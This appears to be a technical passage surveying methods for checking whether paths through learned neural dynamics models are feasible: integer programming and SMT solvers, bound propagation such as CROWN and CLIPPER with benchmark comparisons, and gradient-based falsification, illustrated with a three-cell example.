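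Say and colleagues later ran the basic encoding over much longer horizons, with a limit of 6,000 seconds per problem. Every hidden layer in their networks had 32 units.

| Problem | Hidden layers | Steps | On/off variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reservoirs | 1 | 500 | 16,000 | Best plan in 33 s |
| Four reservoirs | 1 | 500 | 16,000 | Best plan in 301 s |
| Heating, three rooms | 1 | 100 | 3,200 | Best plan in 260 s |
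| Heating, six rooms | 1 | 100 | 3,200 | Plan found, not proved best |
| Navigation, 8-by-8 maze | 2 | 100 | 6,400 | No plan found |
| Navigation, 10-by-10 maze | 2 | 100 | 6,400 | No plan found |

The number of on/off variables evidently doesn't predict difficulty well. The three-reservoir problem had the most, yet the solver finished it without branching. On the navigation problems, the solver examined more than 27,000 subproblems without finding a plan or proving that none existed. A path query that ended this way would be reported as "unknown".

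Extra inequalities could make solving much faster. The one-step reward bounds that Say and colleagues add to every copy cut the solving time for the three-room heating problem from 260 to 88 seconds, and the number of subproblems from 289,529 to 2,501. But they tripled the time for the three-reservoir problem, which was already easy.

These times do not carry over directly to path queries. A path query can stop at the first witness, whereas a planner has to prove that its plan is optimal. The cell at each step of a path query also narrows the ranges. But a path query has to cover a whole cell of starting states, while these planning problems start from a single known state.

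A witness from an exact solver may depend on a region where the learned model is wrong, because the solver searches every state and input that the constraints allow, including combinations far from the training data. A similar failure occurred on some four-reservoir problems, where the plan that was optimal in the learned model did worse in the simulator than one found by approximate search. Wu and colleagues traced this to errors in the model. The optimal plan's predicted rewards depended on those errors, and in the simulator the plan pushed the water past its safety threshold.

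### How SMT solvers search

An SMT solver handles the logic and the arithmetic separately. Each ReLU unit is either "on", with z ≥ 0 and y = z, or "off", with z ≤ 0 and y = 0. A Boolean search chooses one of these cases for some of the units. A linear-arithmetic solver, usually based on the simplex method for linear programs, then checks whether those choices are compatible with the rest of the query. If they are not, the linear-arithmetic solver returns a set of constraints that contradict each other. The search records the choices involved as a learned conflict, a combination it will not try again.

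In the three-cell model, a learned conflict can shorten the search. Suppose the solver tries an assignment with the unit on at step 3 and off at step 4. If the unit is on at step 3, x(3) is above 1.5 and x(4) = 2.5x(3) − 2.25 + u(3). The input is never negative, so x(4) is also above 1.5 and the unit must be on at step 4. The solver records that "on, then off" is impossible for these two steps and skips every other assignment that contains it.

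The argument uses only one transition and does not depend on a particular cell, so it holds for every pair of neighbouring steps. Adding the resulting constraint to every pair reduces the possible patterns in a ten-copy query from 1,024 to 11, since the unit can switch on at most once and never switches off. A general-purpose solver does not detect that the copies are identical, so it may have to learn the same conflict at each step unless the user adds the constraint for the other steps.

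SMT solvers differ in how soon they split ReLUs into cases. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki et al., 2021) points out that a general nonlinear model checker would turn every ReLU into an either/or choice at the start, which makes the running time intractable. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) delays the choice. It starts with only the linear constraints and treats each ReLU's input z and output y as separate variables that may temporarily violate y = ReLU(z). It then repairs the violations one at a time by changing y to match z or z to match y, and splits a ReLU into cases only when repeated repairs have failed.

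For the path A, B, C with inputs up to 0.35, the linear constraints alone allow x(1) = 1.2, y = 1 and x(2) = 2.35. But at x(1) = 1.2 the unit's input is −0.6, so y should be 0. Setting y to 0 takes x(2) out of C, and the linear solver may then raise y again. After a few rounds, Reluplex splits the unit into on and off cases, finds that the off case is infeasible, and obtains a witness from the on case. In a large network, many units never need to be split because repairs or tighter bounds resolve them.

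Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, keeps this lazy splitting. It also derives bounds across the layers of the network and can divide a query among several processors.

Say and colleagues note that the problem Reluplex solves is very similar to theirs with no reward and a horizon of one step. To use such a verifier on a longer path, one can combine the T copies into a single deep network with inputs x(0) and u(0), …, u(T−1). Many verifiers accept constraints only on a network's inputs and outputs, so the combined network should also output every intermediate state, which lets the user constrain each one to its cell.

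### Finding which steps are responsible

Many SMT solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, which is the set of constraints used in a proof of infeasibility. If the user labels each constraint with its step, the core shows which steps make the path infeasible.

In the path A, A, B, C with inputs up to 0.2, x(1) lies in A and is therefore at most 1, so x(2) is at most 1.45 and x(3) is at most 1.675. A core for this path consists of the upper edge of A at step 1, the last two transitions with their input limits, and the lower edge of C at step 3. The first transition and the constraint that x(2) lies in B are irrelevant. The core therefore rules out every path in which C comes exactly two steps after A.

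If the proof involved case splits, the core has to include every constraint used in any case. In the branch-and-bound example, the off case needed the lower edge of C and the on case needed only x(1) ≤ 1.45, so the core for the whole path must include both.

Solvers do not guarantee the smallest core. A user can try to shrink one by removing a constraint, solving again, and leaving the constraint out if the query is still infeasible. Integer-programming solvers can find a similar set of constraints, usually called an irreducible infeasible subsystem, but finding one can take many more solves when the problem has on/off variables.

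With the big-M encoding, an infeasibility proof can also depend on a cell whose constraint is not in the core. If L and U were computed from cell B, the proof may depend on B through those bounds. The loop should then either treat B as part of the core or recompute the bounds without B and solve again. Otherwise it might drop B and wrongly exclude other paths.

### Smooth activations

Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh can't be divided into a finite set of linear pieces, but the curve can be enclosed between straight lines. Between 0 and 1, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.76) lies below tanh, and the tangent at 0.5 lies above it. Both stay within 0.1 of the curve. An integer program can use these lines in place of the function. Shorter segments make the enclosure tighter but require more on/off variables.

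Sidrane and colleagues developed this method for neural feedback systems whose dynamics are known but nonlinear. Their algorithm, OVERT, breaks each equation into functions of one variable and simple sums. It treats sin(x² + y − log z), for example, as a square, a logarithm and a sine linked by extra variables. It then bounds each function above and below with connected line segments, placed to minimise the area between the segments and the curve. The tests used enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%.

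*Polyhedral Enclosures* extends this to functions of several variables. It covers the function's domain with a grid, divides the grid into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and computes an upper and a lower value at each grid point. The integer program chooses one triangle and interpolates between the values at its corners. The basic version needs an on/off variable for each triangle. For 1,000 triangles, numbering them in binary reduces the on/off variables from 1,000 to 10 but adds continuous variables. Akinwande and colleagues found that their tool, OvertPoly, performed better on a set of standard control problems than the OVERT verifier and CORA, a leading tool that propagates sets of states.

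The big-M encoding of a ReLU dynamics model is exact. Tanh units are instead enclosed in an over-approximation, so the trace is infeasible if the solver finds no solution, but any solution it finds may be spurious. Running the network from that solution's starting state with its inputs shows whether it is a real witness.

The other approach keeps the smooth functions and weakens the question slightly. No known algorithm is guaranteed to decide every such query exactly, so a delta-complete solver returns one of two answers for a small tolerance δ that the user chooses. "Unsat" means that the query has no solution. "Delta-sat" means that it has a solution if every equation and inequality may be off by up to δ. The best-known delta-complete solver, dReal, starts with a box containing all possible values of the variables, uses the constraints to trim it, and splits it into smaller boxes. It returns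 "unsat" once it has eliminated every box, and "delta-sat" when a remaining box is so small that it meets the constraints to within δ.

A delta-sat result does not show that a path is feasible. If the inputs in the three-cell example can go up to 0.32, the highest possible x(2) is 1.995, so the path A, B, C is spurious by a margin of 0.005. With δ = 0.01, a state of 1.995 counts as being in C, and the solver may return delta-sat. With δ = 0.0001, the slack that builds up over two steps is too small to close the gap, so the solver must return unsat.

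In the refinement loop, a delta-sat answer counts as unknown until running the network confirms a witness. Even an unconfirmed answer means that tiny errors might be enough to make the path feasible. A learned model's prediction errors are usually much larger than δ, so an engineer who cares about the physical system might reasonably treat such a path as dangerous.

### Which solver to choose

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT, their integer-programming method, with dReal on two control problems, allowing 12 hours for each. Both systems were safe, and the solver had to prove it. The pendulum problem had 25 steps and a controller with two hidden layers of 25 units. OVERT finished in 77 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. The other problem, a cart with a rotating weight, had 15 steps and a controller with three hidden layers of 25 units. OVERT took 79 seconds and dReal took 12,655. OVERT's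 times include a separate query for every shorter horizon.

A third tool, NNV, computes reachable sets instead of solving a query. By step 8 of the cart problem it was tracking nearly two million polytopes, and it did not finish within the limit. Sidrane and colleagues also tried Reluplex in an early prototype and found integer programming faster, but they give no times. In their experiments, on/off variables from the neural network slowed the solver much more than those from the enclosed dynamics. This is discouraging for learned dynamics, where the entire model is a network.

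dReal is a general tool for nonlinear arithmetic, so these results say little about SMT solvers that specialise in linear constraints. Goyal, Bergman and Duggirala, in *Generating Longest Counterexample*, provide a closer comparison, although without neural networks. They studied systems that switch between modes with linear dynamics, and looked for the trajectory that spends the most time steps in an unsafe region. They wrote the problem both as a big-M integer program for the Gurobi solver and as an SMT problem for Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver.

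Gurobi was faster than Z3 on all nine benchmarks. The smallest gap was about tenfold, on a bouncing ball attached to a string, where Gurobi took 0.03 seconds and Z3 took 0.3. The largest was on a platoon of vehicles with 30 state variables, where Gurobi took 0.91 seconds and Z3 took 360. However, the task may favour integer programming because it involves maximising a quantity, which integer programming solvers are built to do, while SMT solvers mainly decide whether a solution exists. The gap might be smaller on a plain path query.

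Z3 was slower but more reliable. In early tests the integer program returned a trajectory that was not a counterexample, because a poorly chosen M had made the calculation numerically unstable. Goyal and colleagues compared the integer program's results with Z3's until they found a value of M that worked. Z3 avoids this instability because it does linear arithmetic with exact fractions. In a path query, computing L and U separately for each unit reduces the risk by keeping the constants no larger than necessary.

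There seems to be no published comparison of the two approaches on an unrolled dynamics network. On the available evidence, integer programming is the better first choice for a ReLU model with tight bounds, especially if the engineer also wants to know how close the path comes to being feasible. An SMT solver is more attractive when the proof must avoid rounding errors or when the loop needs cores to decide which cells to split. It also suits loops that pose many similar queries, such as those for successive prefixes of a path, because it can reuse what it derived in earlier queries. For a small model with smooth activations, dReal avoids the need to construct enclosures, but its results above suggest trying enclosures and integer programming first if the network has more than a few dozen units.

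Large networks are a problem for all of these methods. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, attribute this to the limited ability of SMT and integer-programming methods to use GPU parallelism. *Closing the Loop* states that integer-programming encodings do not scale to large networks. Both papers present competing methods, but the navigation results are consistent with their claims. Even though the navigation model had only 64 hidden units, 6,000 seconds were not enough to find a single 100-step plan.

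## Ruling out a path with bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Exact solvers spend most of their time determining which ReLU units are active. Bound propagation postpones this work. It computes a box guaranteed to contain every state the network can reach at the next step, then checks whether the box overlaps the next cell of the path. If it does not, no trajectory can take that step, so the path is spurious.

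If the box overlaps the next cell, this proves nothing, because the box is usually too large. Bound propagation can therefore refute a path but almost never confirms one. It confirms a path only when the box lies entirely inside the next cell at every step and inside the unsafe region at the last, since every starting state then gives a witness, but simulating a single trajectory would confirm such a path much faster.

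### Following the path with boxes

The simplest form of bound propagation is interval propagation, which uses interval arithmetic to carry bounds through the network. On an abstract path, it runs the set-based check with boxes in place of exact sets. It starts with the smallest box around the initial states in the first cell, passes that box and the input range through one copy of the network, trims the result to the next cell, and repeats with what remains. At the last step, it also trims the box to the unsafe region. The path is spurious if nothing remains at any step; otherwise, the verdict is unknown.

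For the path A, B, C with inputs up to 0.2, the trimmed range for x(1) is [1, 1.45] and the range for x(2) is [1.25, 1.675]. C starts at 2, so the path is spurious. No branching is needed, because the range for x(2) is already computed from the trimmed range for x(1).

The trimmed box describes only trajectories that have followed the path so far. A path that enters B from elsewhere needs its own bounds, although paths that begin with the same cells can share the bounds for those cells.

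### Replacing each unit by two lines

The residual form of the three-cell model has already shown how intervals lose the link between two terms that depend on the same state. In one step from B without any input, the change in the state is

g(x) = 0.75 − 0.5x + ReLU(2x − 3)

and for x between 1 and 2 it really lies between 0 and 0.75. Interval propagation adds the ranges of the two parts, [−0.25, 0.25] and [0, 1], and gets [−0.25, 1.25].

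Linear bound propagation avoids this by keeping x in the formulas. Its best-known version is CROWN. A ReLU unit is unstable if its input z can be either negative or positive, so that its limits satisfy L < 0 < U. CROWN encloses each unstable unit between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the same as in the relaxation of the big-M encoding. Units that are always on or always off keep their exact formulas. In the example, L = −1 and U = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which equals x − 1. Adding the other terms gives g(x) ≤ 0.5x − 0.25. This bound is largest at x = 2, where it equals 0.75, the true maximum of g.

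In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. To bound the output from above, CROWN replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of those units' inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the units in the layer before. CROWN substitutes these in and repeats the process until only the network's inputs are left. The resulting linear formula reaches its maximum over a box when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every other variable is at its lower limit.

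Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation in this pass to that of one gradient. The pass needs L and U for every unstable unit beforehand. Interval propagation computes them quickly. Running the backward pass separately for each unit, starting from the first layer, gives tighter values but takes more computation.

### Tuning the slopes

The lower line has a free slope, α. CROWN usually sets it to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. For the change g over B, the lower bound is

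g(x) ≥ (2α − 0.5)x + 0.75 − 3α.

With α = 0, the smallest value is −0.25, at x = 2. With α = 1, it is −0.75, at x = 1. But with α = 0.25, the coefficient of x is zero and the bound is exactly 0. This proves that the state never decreases in B, and the result applies to every copy of the network where the state is in B.

An extension called alpha-CROWN improves the bound by gradient ascent on the slopes, using a separate slope α for each unstable unit. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

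Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that CROWN's bounds can become looser when the limits on a unit's input become tighter. This can happen because a fixed rule chooses the slopes. In the example, if x lies between 1 and 1.9, the unit's input is between −1 and 0.8, the area rule picks α = 0, and the lower bound on g is −0.2. If x must also be at least 1.2, the unit's input is between −0.6 and 0.8, the rule switches to α = 1, and the bound drops to −0.45. A path check narrows ranges at every step, so it can run into this problem often. Keeping the old bound whenever it is tighter avoids this, since the old bound remains valid on the smaller range.

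### One box per step or one formula for the whole path

Restarting from a box at each step discards any relationship between the state variables. Suppose a system has two variables and each step turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), with both starting between −1 and 1. After one step, each variable lies between −2 and 2. Applying the next step to that box gives values up to 4. But the first variable after two steps is (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a, which never exceeds 2. It could reach 4 only from the corner of the box where a + b and a − b are both 2, and no starting state leads to that corner.

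The alternative is to treat all the copies as one deep network and carry the linear formula back to x(0) and the inputs, which gives the exact answer, 2a. *Closing the Loop* calls this symbolic reachability and the step-by-step method concrete reachability.

Carrying formulas back along an abstract path can give a looser bound than bounding each step separately, because the formula does not include the interior cells. Suppose the three-cell model has no inputs, starts in B and must still be in B after one step. The first copy gives x(1) ≤ 1.5x(0) − 0.25. For x(1) between 1.25 and 2, the second copy gives x(2) ≤ 1.83x(1) − 0.92, which is at most 2.75. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives x(2) ≤ 2.75x(0) − 1.375, which is 4.125 at x(0) = 2. But a trajectory from 2 moves to 2.75 on its first step, which is outside B, so it doesn't follow the path. A path check should therefore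 compute both kinds of bound and keep the tighter one at each step.

Even the better of the two bounds can be loose. Suppose the middle cell in the two-variable system requires the first variable to be at least 1.5, so a + b ≥ 1.5. Since b is at most 1, a must be at least 0.5, and the first variable after two steps, 2a, must be at least 1. The step-by-step method gives a lower bound of only −0.5, and the carried-back formula gives −2.

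Adding the cell's edge to the formula with a multiplier recovers the right answer. The quantity a + b − 1.5 is never negative on the path, so subtracting a positive multiple of it from 2a can only make the result smaller. With a multiplier of 2,

2a ≥ 2a − 2(a + b − 1.5) = 3 − 2b ≥ 1.

Any non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound, so software can tune the multiplier and the slopes together by gradient ascent. Beta-CROWN uses this standard optimisation technique for split ReLU units, as described below.

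Interior cells also restrict earlier states, so they can shrink the starting box. In the three-cell example with inputs up to 0.2, a trajectory from A reaches B only if x(0) is at least 0.1, so the check can discard the rest of A. Li and colleagues mention Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier that prunes the input box using linear constraints that earlier versions discarded. Cell edges could supply such constraints.

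### Where to split

If the bounds still overlap the unsafe region at the end of the path, the check can split any of several parts of the problem to get smaller cases, then bound each case separately.

One option is to split an unstable ReLU unit into an "on" case and an "off" case, as an integer-programming solver does. For the change g over B, the "on" case replaces the unit by its input, so g(x) = 1.5x − 2.25. Its smallest value over B is −0.75, at x = 1. But the unit is off at x = 1, so that point does not belong to this case. Ordinary CROWN misses this because it does not use the condition 2x − 3 ≥ 0. Beta-CROWN adds the condition with a multiplier, β. With β = 0.75,

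1.5x − 2.25 − 0.75(2x − 3) = 0,

so the bound is 0, which is exact. Beta-CROWN tunes all the slopes and multipliers together and can handle many cases in parallel on a GPU.

Another option is to split the range of the first state or of an input. Cutting B at its midpoint, 1.5, settles the unit in both halves without any multiplier. In higher dimensions, the choice of coordinate matters. Li and colleagues describe two rules. One cuts the widest coordinate, and the other cuts the coordinate with the largest product of width and coefficient size in the linear bound. They usually prefer the second. With either rule, alpha-beta-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. In a path query with freely chosen inputs, however, every step adds coordinates. A 20-step path with four state variables and two inputs per step has 44 coordinates, and cutting each one once would produce about 18 trillion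 boxes.

The check can also split an intermediate state, x(t). This tightens the bounds on everything after step t without first finding which starting states lead to each half. For an abstract path, this means splitting one of the path's cells only during the check. The abstraction does not change, so the model checker has no extra cells to handle.

### CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop* (September 2026) presents CLIPPER, an algorithm that can make all these kinds of split. It comes from some of the researchers behind OvertPoly, the integer-programming tool for neural feedback systems. CLIPPER is for systems whose dynamics are known equations and where only the controller is a neural network.

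CLIPPER unrolls the closed loop into one graph with a section for each time step. Each section contains a copy of the controller, a node for each nonlinear function in the dynamics, and a linear node that combines their outputs with any disturbance to produce the next state. CLIPPER starts from the same grid-based enclosures of the dynamics as OvertPoly. It covers all the pieces of each enclosure with one linear function above and one below, so it doesn't need OvertPoly's on/off variables for choosing a piece. It can tune the slopes of these functions by gradient steps, much as alpha-CROWN does for ReLU units. Bound propagation can then run through the dynamics and the controller together.

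CLIPPER normally uses one box per step. If that fails to prove the specification, it carries formulas back through several steps to tighten the bounds where the check failed. To choose what to split, it estimates how strongly the final bound depends on each state and controller unit, then picks the one with the largest effect. When it splits an intermediate state, it recomputes the boxes for all later steps separately for each piece, then carries the later formulas back to that piece.

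The tests used 12 problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. The specifications require trajectories to avoid unsafe states, reach a goal, or both. Four of the specifications are false. On those, the tools only had to compute the reachable sets, and CLIPPER did so for all four. The table shows times in seconds for the other eight. OvertPoly and OVERT are the two integer-programming tools, and CORA propagates sets of states.

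| Problem | States | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | failed |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | unsupported | unsupported | 265.1 |
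| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | unsupported | unsupported | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | unsupported | unsupported | failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | failed | unsupported | unsupported | failed |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, CORA solved 8, and the integer-programming tools solved 4 each. On the unicycle, a simple model of a car, CLIPPER was about 50 times faster than OvertPoly and 200 times faster than OVERT. The integer-programming tools require ReLU controllers, so they could not be used on the last five problems in the table.

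CORA was much faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation problems. The paper's likely explanation is that the set of reachable states rotates as the vehicle turns, while CLIPPER reports each set as a box aligned with the axes. This loses precision, as in the two-variable system above. CORA's sets can tilt, so it loses less. CLIPPER makes up for its looser boxes by splitting more, which takes time.

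In a separate experiment, CLIPPER divided the problem into 96 pieces, once by splitting only the first state and once by splitting intermediate states as well. Splitting intermediate states took 15 to 25% longer and reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle and 1.7 on attitude control. These are volumes in four and six dimensions, so the set became only about 8 or 9% narrower per coordinate on average. That could still be enough to separate a box from an unsafe cell that it barely touches.

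CLIPPER can split controller units, but it never did so on the 12 problems. Most of the looseness came from the enclosures of the dynamics. The unicycle's controller has 500 ReLU units, but only seven were unstable in the first pass. A learned dynamics model would probably behave differently because it has no equations to enclose, so all the looseness would come from its units. Splitting units might then matter most, and the benchmark results don't test it.

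A harder test used the emergency braking system that Cai, Fan and Bak had studied, where 3,868 cells remained neither falsified nor proven safe. The system's dynamics are linear, but each step contains a large convolutional network that generates a camera image and sets the braking force. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these cells safe, some of them with a simple braking-distance argument that needs no network analysis. The other 2,752 remained unresolved after 120 GPU-hours of experiments. According to the paper, resolving them will probably require splitting the network's units, which CLIPPER's selection rule did not do in this test either.

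### Using alpha-beta-CROWN on a dynamics model

Alpha-beta-CROWN is a verifier that combines linear bounds, tuned slopes and branch-and-bound. It accepts any function built from a list of supported operations, so a neural dynamics model needs no special treatment. The tutorial by Li and colleagues applies it to the residual model x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1·N(x(t)), where N is a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 16 units. A few lines of code bound the next state for every x(t) between −1 and 1, and repeating the call from each new box bounds the state over several steps. Checking an abstract path would only require intersecting each new box with the next cell on the path before the next call.

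The tool can also check the whole path at once, because it can prove statements of the form "for every point in this box, at least one of these quantities is positive". The engineer writes a function that runs all T copies of the network and returns how far each state lies outside each edge of its cell. For the path A, B, C, these outputs are 1 − x(1), x(1) − 2, 2 − x(2) and x(2) − 3. A trajectory follows the path only if none of them is positive, so the path is spurious if every allowed combination of x(0), u(0) and u(1) makes at least one output positive.

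After splitting, different parts of the starting box can leave the path at different steps, and the verifier has to find only one violated edge for each part. The verifier accepts only boxes as input sets. If the initial states form another shape, the engineer can enclose them in a box and add an output that is positive outside the true set.

The disadvantage of this version is that the verifier treats the cells as conditions on the output and does not automatically use them to narrow the states in between. The step-by-step version does narrow those states, but it loses the relationships between variables at each new box. Running the step-by-step version first seems sensible because it takes little computation and may stop after a few steps. The ranges it finds can then serve as limits on the units in the longer calculation.

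Alpha-beta-CROWN begins with a gradient search for a counterexample. If that fails, it computes bounds once without splitting, and only then starts branch-and-bound. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", which for this encoding mean that the path is spurious, feasible or undecided. The tutorial reports no timings for long unrolled dynamics models, so it shows that the query can be posed but not how far it scales. For path queries already written for dReal, a compatibility layer accepts dReal's Python commands after a change to the import line.

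### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

The competition's neural-network category offers the broadest comparison of these methods over many time steps, although its dynamics are again known equations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. One of the four tools, CROWN-Reach, bounds the controller with the methods described above and encloses the dynamics with polynomials. It verified the unicycle in 10.5 seconds and the quadrotor in 3,466 seconds, but for the quadrotor it had to divide the initial states into 1,024 boxes. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds.

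These successes do not contradict the failures in the CLIPPER comparison. The competition's problems mostly use continuous time, whereas the CLIPPER tests replaced the equations with versions that use fixed time steps, which changes how the systems behave. A learned model that predicts one step at a time is closer to the CLIPPER tests.

Spacecraft docking remained unsolved in both. Its dynamics are linear and its controller is moderately small, but Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to its nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulations look safe, but the set CORA computes grows uncontrollably. An unsafe region with a curved boundary could cause similar trouble in a path query, even if the dynamics model is easy to bound.

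The way a network is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. On the navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of uncertain states. Similar training may also make dynamics models faster to verify, but the competition does not test this.

Verification remains difficult over many time steps. In one competition task, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart for 500 control steps, one every 0.02 seconds. Only CORA proved the specification, and only after shrinking the range of initial states to 40% of its original width in every coordinate. All the controllers in the competition are also small, with at most about a thousand units.

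### Better splits and joint bounds

Two lines of work from 2026 could reduce the number of cases that branch-and-bound has to examine. The first changes the order of the splits. By default, alpha-beta-CROWN tries splits on a short list of units and chooses the one that improves the bounds most. Davis and colleagues look two levels ahead for the first few splits, when a bad choice does the most harm, and then return to the default.

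On six image classifiers, this made alpha-beta-CROWN 15 to 24% faster on properties that needed branching to prove. It proved 413 of them, up from 411. The effect was sometimes larger in Marabou, the SMT-based verifier, which solved 47 of the 235 problems in one set, up from 30. A hard problem from another set took 66 seconds instead of 538, but an easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2. A refinement loop that runs thousands of easy path queries might therefore lose time overall, unless it looks ahead only on queries that have already proved difficult.

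The other line of work addresses a weakness that choosing better slopes cannot fix. Take two units, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b), with a and b between −1 and 1. Their upper lines, (a + b)/2 + 1 and (a − b)/2 + 1, add up to a + 2, so the bound on the sum is 3. These lines have no free slope to adjust. The true maximum is 2, because the two units cannot both be large. Bounding each unit separately loses this information, and the joint inequality ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) ≤ 2 restores it.

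Computing such inequalities for every group of units takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three units at a time. They choose those units with the kind of score verifiers normally use to decide where to split, and add the inequalities before branching begins. They tested the method in Marabou on 344 robustness queries for handwritten-digit classifiers, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with its usual bounds and 301 with the selected joint inequalities. When it computed joint inequalities for nearly all units, it solved only 94, because calculating them took too long.

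None of these tests used a dynamics model, but joint inequalities could take less computation in path queries because they can be reused. If an inequality between units of one copy holds for every state in a cell and every allowed input, it holds whenever a path visits that cell. The refinement loop could therefore compute it once and reuse it at other steps and on other paths. If the loop later splits the cell, the inequality remains valid for both halves.

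## Searching for a real trajectory with gradients

Gradient search can find a witness quickly but, unlike bound propagation, it can never prove a path spurious. A loss function measures how far a trajectory strays from the cells it should visit, and an optimiser adjusts the starting state and the inputs until the loss reaches zero or stops falling.

Engineers call this kind of search falsification, because its aim is to find a violation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method, which is to choose a loss that falls as behaviour becomes less safe, set a threshold below which the behaviour counts as a violation, and minimise the loss. The methods it surveys mostly treat the system as a black box, which one can run but not look inside. A neural dynamics model doesn't need this restriction,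 because one backward pass through the unrolled network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every unknown.

### Single shooting

In single shooting, the unknowns are the starting state x(0) and the inputs u(0), …, u(T−1). Running the network from these values produces all the later states, so every candidate is a genuine trajectory of the network, though it may miss some of the cells. The path loss adds up the misses:

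L = d(x(0), P(0))² + d(x(1), P(1))² + … + d(x(T), P(T))²

Here d(x, P) is the distance from x to the nearest point of the cell P, so it is zero if x is inside P. If the initial or unsafe region covers only part of its cell, that part replaces the cell in the formula. For a cell with slanted faces, each given by an inequality w·x ≤ b, one can instead sum max(0, w·x − b)² over the faces. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) uses this form. Either way, the loss is zero exactly when the trajectory follows the path.

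The choice of units matters because a position in metres can outweigh an angle in radians. Corso and colleagues point out that rescaling the variables requires knowing their ranges, which may be unknown in advance. On an abstract path, the width of each cell provides a natural scale.

The optimiser then repeats a projected gradient step. It moves each unknown against its slope by an amount proportional to a step size η, and clips the result to the allowed range:

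- x(0) ← clip(x(0) − η·∂L/∂x(0)) to the initial cell
- u(t) ← clip(u(t) − η·∂L/∂u(t)) to the allowed inputs

In the three-cell model with inputs up to 0.35, suppose the search for a trajectory along the path A, B, C starts from x(0) = 0.4 with both inputs at 0.1 and η = 1. The trajectory goes to 1.05 and then 1.375, which is 0.625 short of C. Increasing u(1) raises x(2) by the same amount, increasing u(0) raises it by half as much, and increasing x(0) raises it by a quarter as much. The first update therefore adds 1.25 to u(1), 0.625 to u(0) and 0.3125 to x(0), and clipping then reduces both inputs to 0.35.

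| Updates | x(0) | u(0) and u(1) | x(1) | x(2) | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.10 | 1.050 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.713 | 0.35 | 1.456 | 1.828 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.798 | 0.35 | 1.499 | 1.850 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.874 | 0.35 | 1.537 | 1.942 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.35 | 1.600 | 2.100 | 0 |

The second and third updates make slow progress because only x(0) can still move. After the third, x(1) is above 1.5 and the ReLU unit is on, so a change in x(0) has five times as much effect on x(2). The fourth update finds the same witness that branch-and-bound found earlier.

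The stopping test should check directly that every state lies in its cell, because a trajectory that narrowly misses a cell can also have a small loss. The squared distance also flattens near the edge of a cell, so the search can approach the edge without crossing it. Aiming for slightly smaller cells avoids this. If the loss stops falling before the test succeeds, the search restarts from another random state and input sequence. A GPU can run many starts in parallel.

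Other methods can supply better starting points than random ones. *Numerical Simulation guided Lazy Abstraction Refinement for Nonlinear Hybrid Automata*, an early draft by Jha, proposes solving a linear program for the abstract path and then simulating the real system from the starting point it gives. In a path query, the relaxation of the integer program also returns a starting state and inputs. These seldom give a real witness, but gradient search can start from them.

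*Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) applies single shooting to hybrid systems, which switch between modes with different differential equations. The loss is the distance to the unsafe set at the trajectory's closest point. The method computes how the state at that point depends on the starting state and the inputs, then adjusts both to reduce the loss, in steps small enough to keep the same sequence of modes. Because this can only improve a trajectory locally, the paper combines it with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local minimum. A path query can use the same combination, but its loss must also include the interior cells.

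### Why long chains are hard

The effect of x(0) on x(T) is the product of the effects of all T copies of the network. In the three-cell model, each copy multiplies a small change by 0.5 when the unit is off and by 2.5 when it is on. Over ten steps the product can be as small as 0.001 or as large as 9,500. Deep-learning researchers call these extremes vanishing and exploding gradients, and both can occur on the same path.

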